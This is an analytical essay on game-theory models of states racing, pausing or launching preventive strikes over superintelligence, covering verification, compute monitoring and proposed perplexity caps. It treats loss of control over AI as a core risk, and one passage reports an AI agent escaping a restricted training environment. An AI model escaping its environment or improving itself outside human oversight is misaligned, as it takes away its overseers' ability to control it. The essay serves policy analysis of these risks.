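Four recent papers discuss when states would race, pause or fight over advanced AI. None of them includes a holding cost, meaning a cost that a state bears for each month it waits. In most of their arguments, a state that doesn't wait builds the AI itself rather than attacking its rival, and this affects which action a holding cost would encourage.

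*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Whoever deploys first pays for the investment and wins the prize if the AI is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe. Safety improves with time, so both players have a reason to wait.

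Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the investment is 1, each player loses 100 if the AI causes ruin, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If ruin were ten times worse, the upper limit would rise to about 251. The lower limit would stay at 1.25 because both players suffer the ruin whoever deploys, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second.

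The result depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. If there is a reasonable chance that neither will deploy, ruin no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a worse catastrophe becomes a stronger reason to hold back. Tan acknowledges that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins, allows stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

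A holding cost that both players bore until one of them deployed would also cancel out, because either player's deployment would end it. The cost would lower only the upper limit, making early deployment look profitable for a smaller prize.

Tan also considers a player that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. With the same numbers, a player that gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent should deploy however small the prize. The belief that one's own AI is safer is common among AI developers, and Tan quotes the heads of several companies using it to justify their work.

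*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Pausing is completely safe but slower, and the winner of a race has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The outcome depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good it would be to win safely.

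The table applies their formulas to evenly matched states when the winner takes everything. Pausing is the better choice when the harm from losing control, divided by the benefit of a safe win, exceeds the figure shown. Their model doesn't include a cost of pausing, so the last row adds one equal to a tenth of the value of a safe win.

| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
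| Little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Little uncertainty, and pausing is costly | 2.4 | 12.5 |

Between the two figures in each row, both states would pause if they trusted each other and race if they didn't. Even a modest cost makes pausing harder, especially for a state whose rival keeps going. Roussel and colleagues recognize that a model with many rounds would be more realistic. They expect that in such a model a state would pause only until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from getting ahead of its rival.

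They argue that growing fear of losing control is making a pause more plausible. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new government institutes from 2023 to 2025. This shows that people were more worried, but not how governments would weigh the danger against falling behind. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a pause.

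In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They point out that a rival would then have a strong reason to attack the US project before it succeeds. The rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could still win. A close race could therefore make an attack less likely, because the rival might still expect to win, but it would leave little time for safety work.

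Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather hold back than race, if each trusts the other to do the same. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so, which is why they say verification doesn't have to be perfect.

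The low figure depends on the chosen payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be 50 percent confident. A cost of waiting would also raise the required confidence, from 11 to 33 percent if restraint reduced each state's payoff by 2 points.

Rendall and colleagues, who don't use a formal model, think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about safety but also less likely to start a preventive war. They also warn that a race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made, into a war. Fighting could then begin without anyone deciding to attack a data center, and the cost of staying ready to attack one would have little to do with why it started.

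Adding a cost of waiting to these accounts mostly encourages a state to resume building its own AI. That could be as dangerous as a strike if Tan is right about the risk of ruin, but the lesson usually drawn from 1967 is about the pressure to strike.

### How readiness could still lead to a strike

If waiting pushes a state toward attack, the most plausible reason is that the state could lose its access to a rival's networks while it waits. That loss would matter most to a state that plans to wait for a limited time and then strike.

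Suppose the two sides in the open race begin talks. For six months the chance of an agreement is 4 percent a month, and if the talks fail it drops to 1 percent. A state that waits for the talks to end, and strikes if they fail, can expect about 41, slightly more than the 40 it would get by striking immediately. Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance each month that the rival finds and closes the state's way into its networks, leaving only missile strikes, which are worth 25. Waiting for the talks to end is then worth about 39, so the state should strike during the talks. The possible loss of access lowers the value of waiting by more than 2 points, while six months of readiness lowers it by only half a point.

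A budget could create a similar deadline. If a legislature is about to stop paying for the strike force, the government may feel it has to use the force before losing it. But a legislature tired of the expense can also make the government stand down, and the cost is small enough that a country afraid of losing the race would probably keep paying, as the United States did during the Cold War.

Public demand for a result is harder to predict, though secret preparations don't create it. A president who had announced that no rival would be allowed to build superintelligence would find it humiliating to watch one try, so the announcement would make standing down less attractive, as public warnings about the straits did for Israel.

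Companies held back by a pause would press the government too, and OpenAI's recent behavior is some evidence of what they might ask for. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company now wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. This is only weak evidence about states, because companies can't launch military strikes. Still, the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone led OpenAI to ask for others to be restrained in the same way, which is closer to seeking a settlement than to demanding a strike.

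The holding cost seems unlikely to push one nuclear power into attacking another. The monthly expense is small in an open race. It can be large in a pause, but a government can end it by restarting development, without risking retaliation or guessing how much damage a strike would do. The exception is a government that fears its own AI more than a war. It would be unwilling to restart and would find waiting expensive, so a strike might look like the least bad option.

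### The prospects for agreed limits

Waiting for an agreement makes sense only if there is some chance of getting one. In late 2026 the leading American companies began to discuss what they might limit and how to measure it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

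OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, its proposal falls well short of the verifiable agreement in the rule.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he doubted that perplexity would work as a limit on its own. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He argued that the measure would be easy to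 game and that a limit based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would leave. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models, particularly if a limit led them to focus on other methods. If the result does apply, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

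Even that might change the decision. If halving the speed of progress also halved the rival's monthly chance of winning the open race, from 5 to 2.5 percent, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 2.1 to 1.1, and the state should wait. A limit can make a strike unnecessary without stopping AI development, but it has to slow the rival. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not reduce the danger Washington sees in China, although it might reassure Beijing.

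The companies seem to understand that governments would have to be involved. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and Altman and Pachocki want an international body that can slow it. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing toward superintelligence. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it were fully committed to a race. This suggests there is more room for an agreement than American politicians' talk of a race implies. But Donald Trump, who has declared that whoever wins AI wins, is among the politicians who would have to negotiate it.

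### Ways to make waiting cheaper

A government that wants to be able to strike without feeling pressure to do so should keep the parts of readiness that take longest to rebuild, such as access to the rival's networks, and let the rest lapse. Aircraft and missile crews can return to alert within days, so they don't need to be on alert constantly. Israel did something similar in 1960, when it kept its call-up small enough to sustain.

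Rotating cyber specialists and alert crews, as Israel has done with its reservists since 2023, would reduce fatigue. But rotation wouldn't preserve a hidden route into a rival's network, which the rival may close at any time. A state can keep several such routes so that it feels less pressure to use one before losing it.

A government could also pause only the largest training runs, or only research in which AI systems improve themselves, while companies kept selling their existing models. This would avoid much of the cost, but the rival would find it harder to tell whether the pause was real.

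Reciprocal steps would lower the cost of pausing more than anything a state could do alone, because much of that cost comes from losing ground to a rival that continues. In the pause example, suppose the two sides slow down together, reducing the holding cost from 1.5 to 0.5 and the rival's monthly chance of winning from 1 to 0.5 percent. Waiting would then be worth 71 to the state, compared with 50 for restarting development. Each side could take a small step and wait for the other to match it, as long as each could see that the other had acted.

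That is difficult to see. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work, because it would need enormous data centers and would not yet be part of the economy. That was a reasonable hope in 2024, but outside observers will find it harder to tell the two apart if companies use the same data centers for both.

Inspectors inside the companies could find out more. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and to have them monitor how much research AI is doing, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Monitoring computing power would help to check a pause, since it could reveal that a company had moved chips from serving customers to training models. But a government might not accept inspectors from a rival country on the same terms as a company accepts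 evaluators it has chosen.

Openness also carries risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the company's scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Katzke and Futerman, drawing on work by Coe and Vaynman, describe the same difficulty between states. Inspections have to reveal enough to create trust, but if they reveal too much, they may help the other side plan an attack by showing it which buildings to bomb.

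Tan adds that good information could be destabilizing late in a race. Verification lets both sides relax while they are far from success, but a side that learns the other is about to succeed may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the benefits. With the numbers used earlier, that share would have to be about 49 percent to remove the incentive to deploy too soon. Such a promise would be hard to negotiate and harder to enforce against a state that had just become dominant.

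Despite these problems, verification could do more than cheaper readiness to prevent a strike. In the open race, cutting the holding cost to zero would not change the decision, but raising the monthly chance of an agreement from 3 to 4 percent would. A government worried about being pushed into a strike would therefore benefit more from funding inspectors and negotiators than from cutting spending on alert crews.
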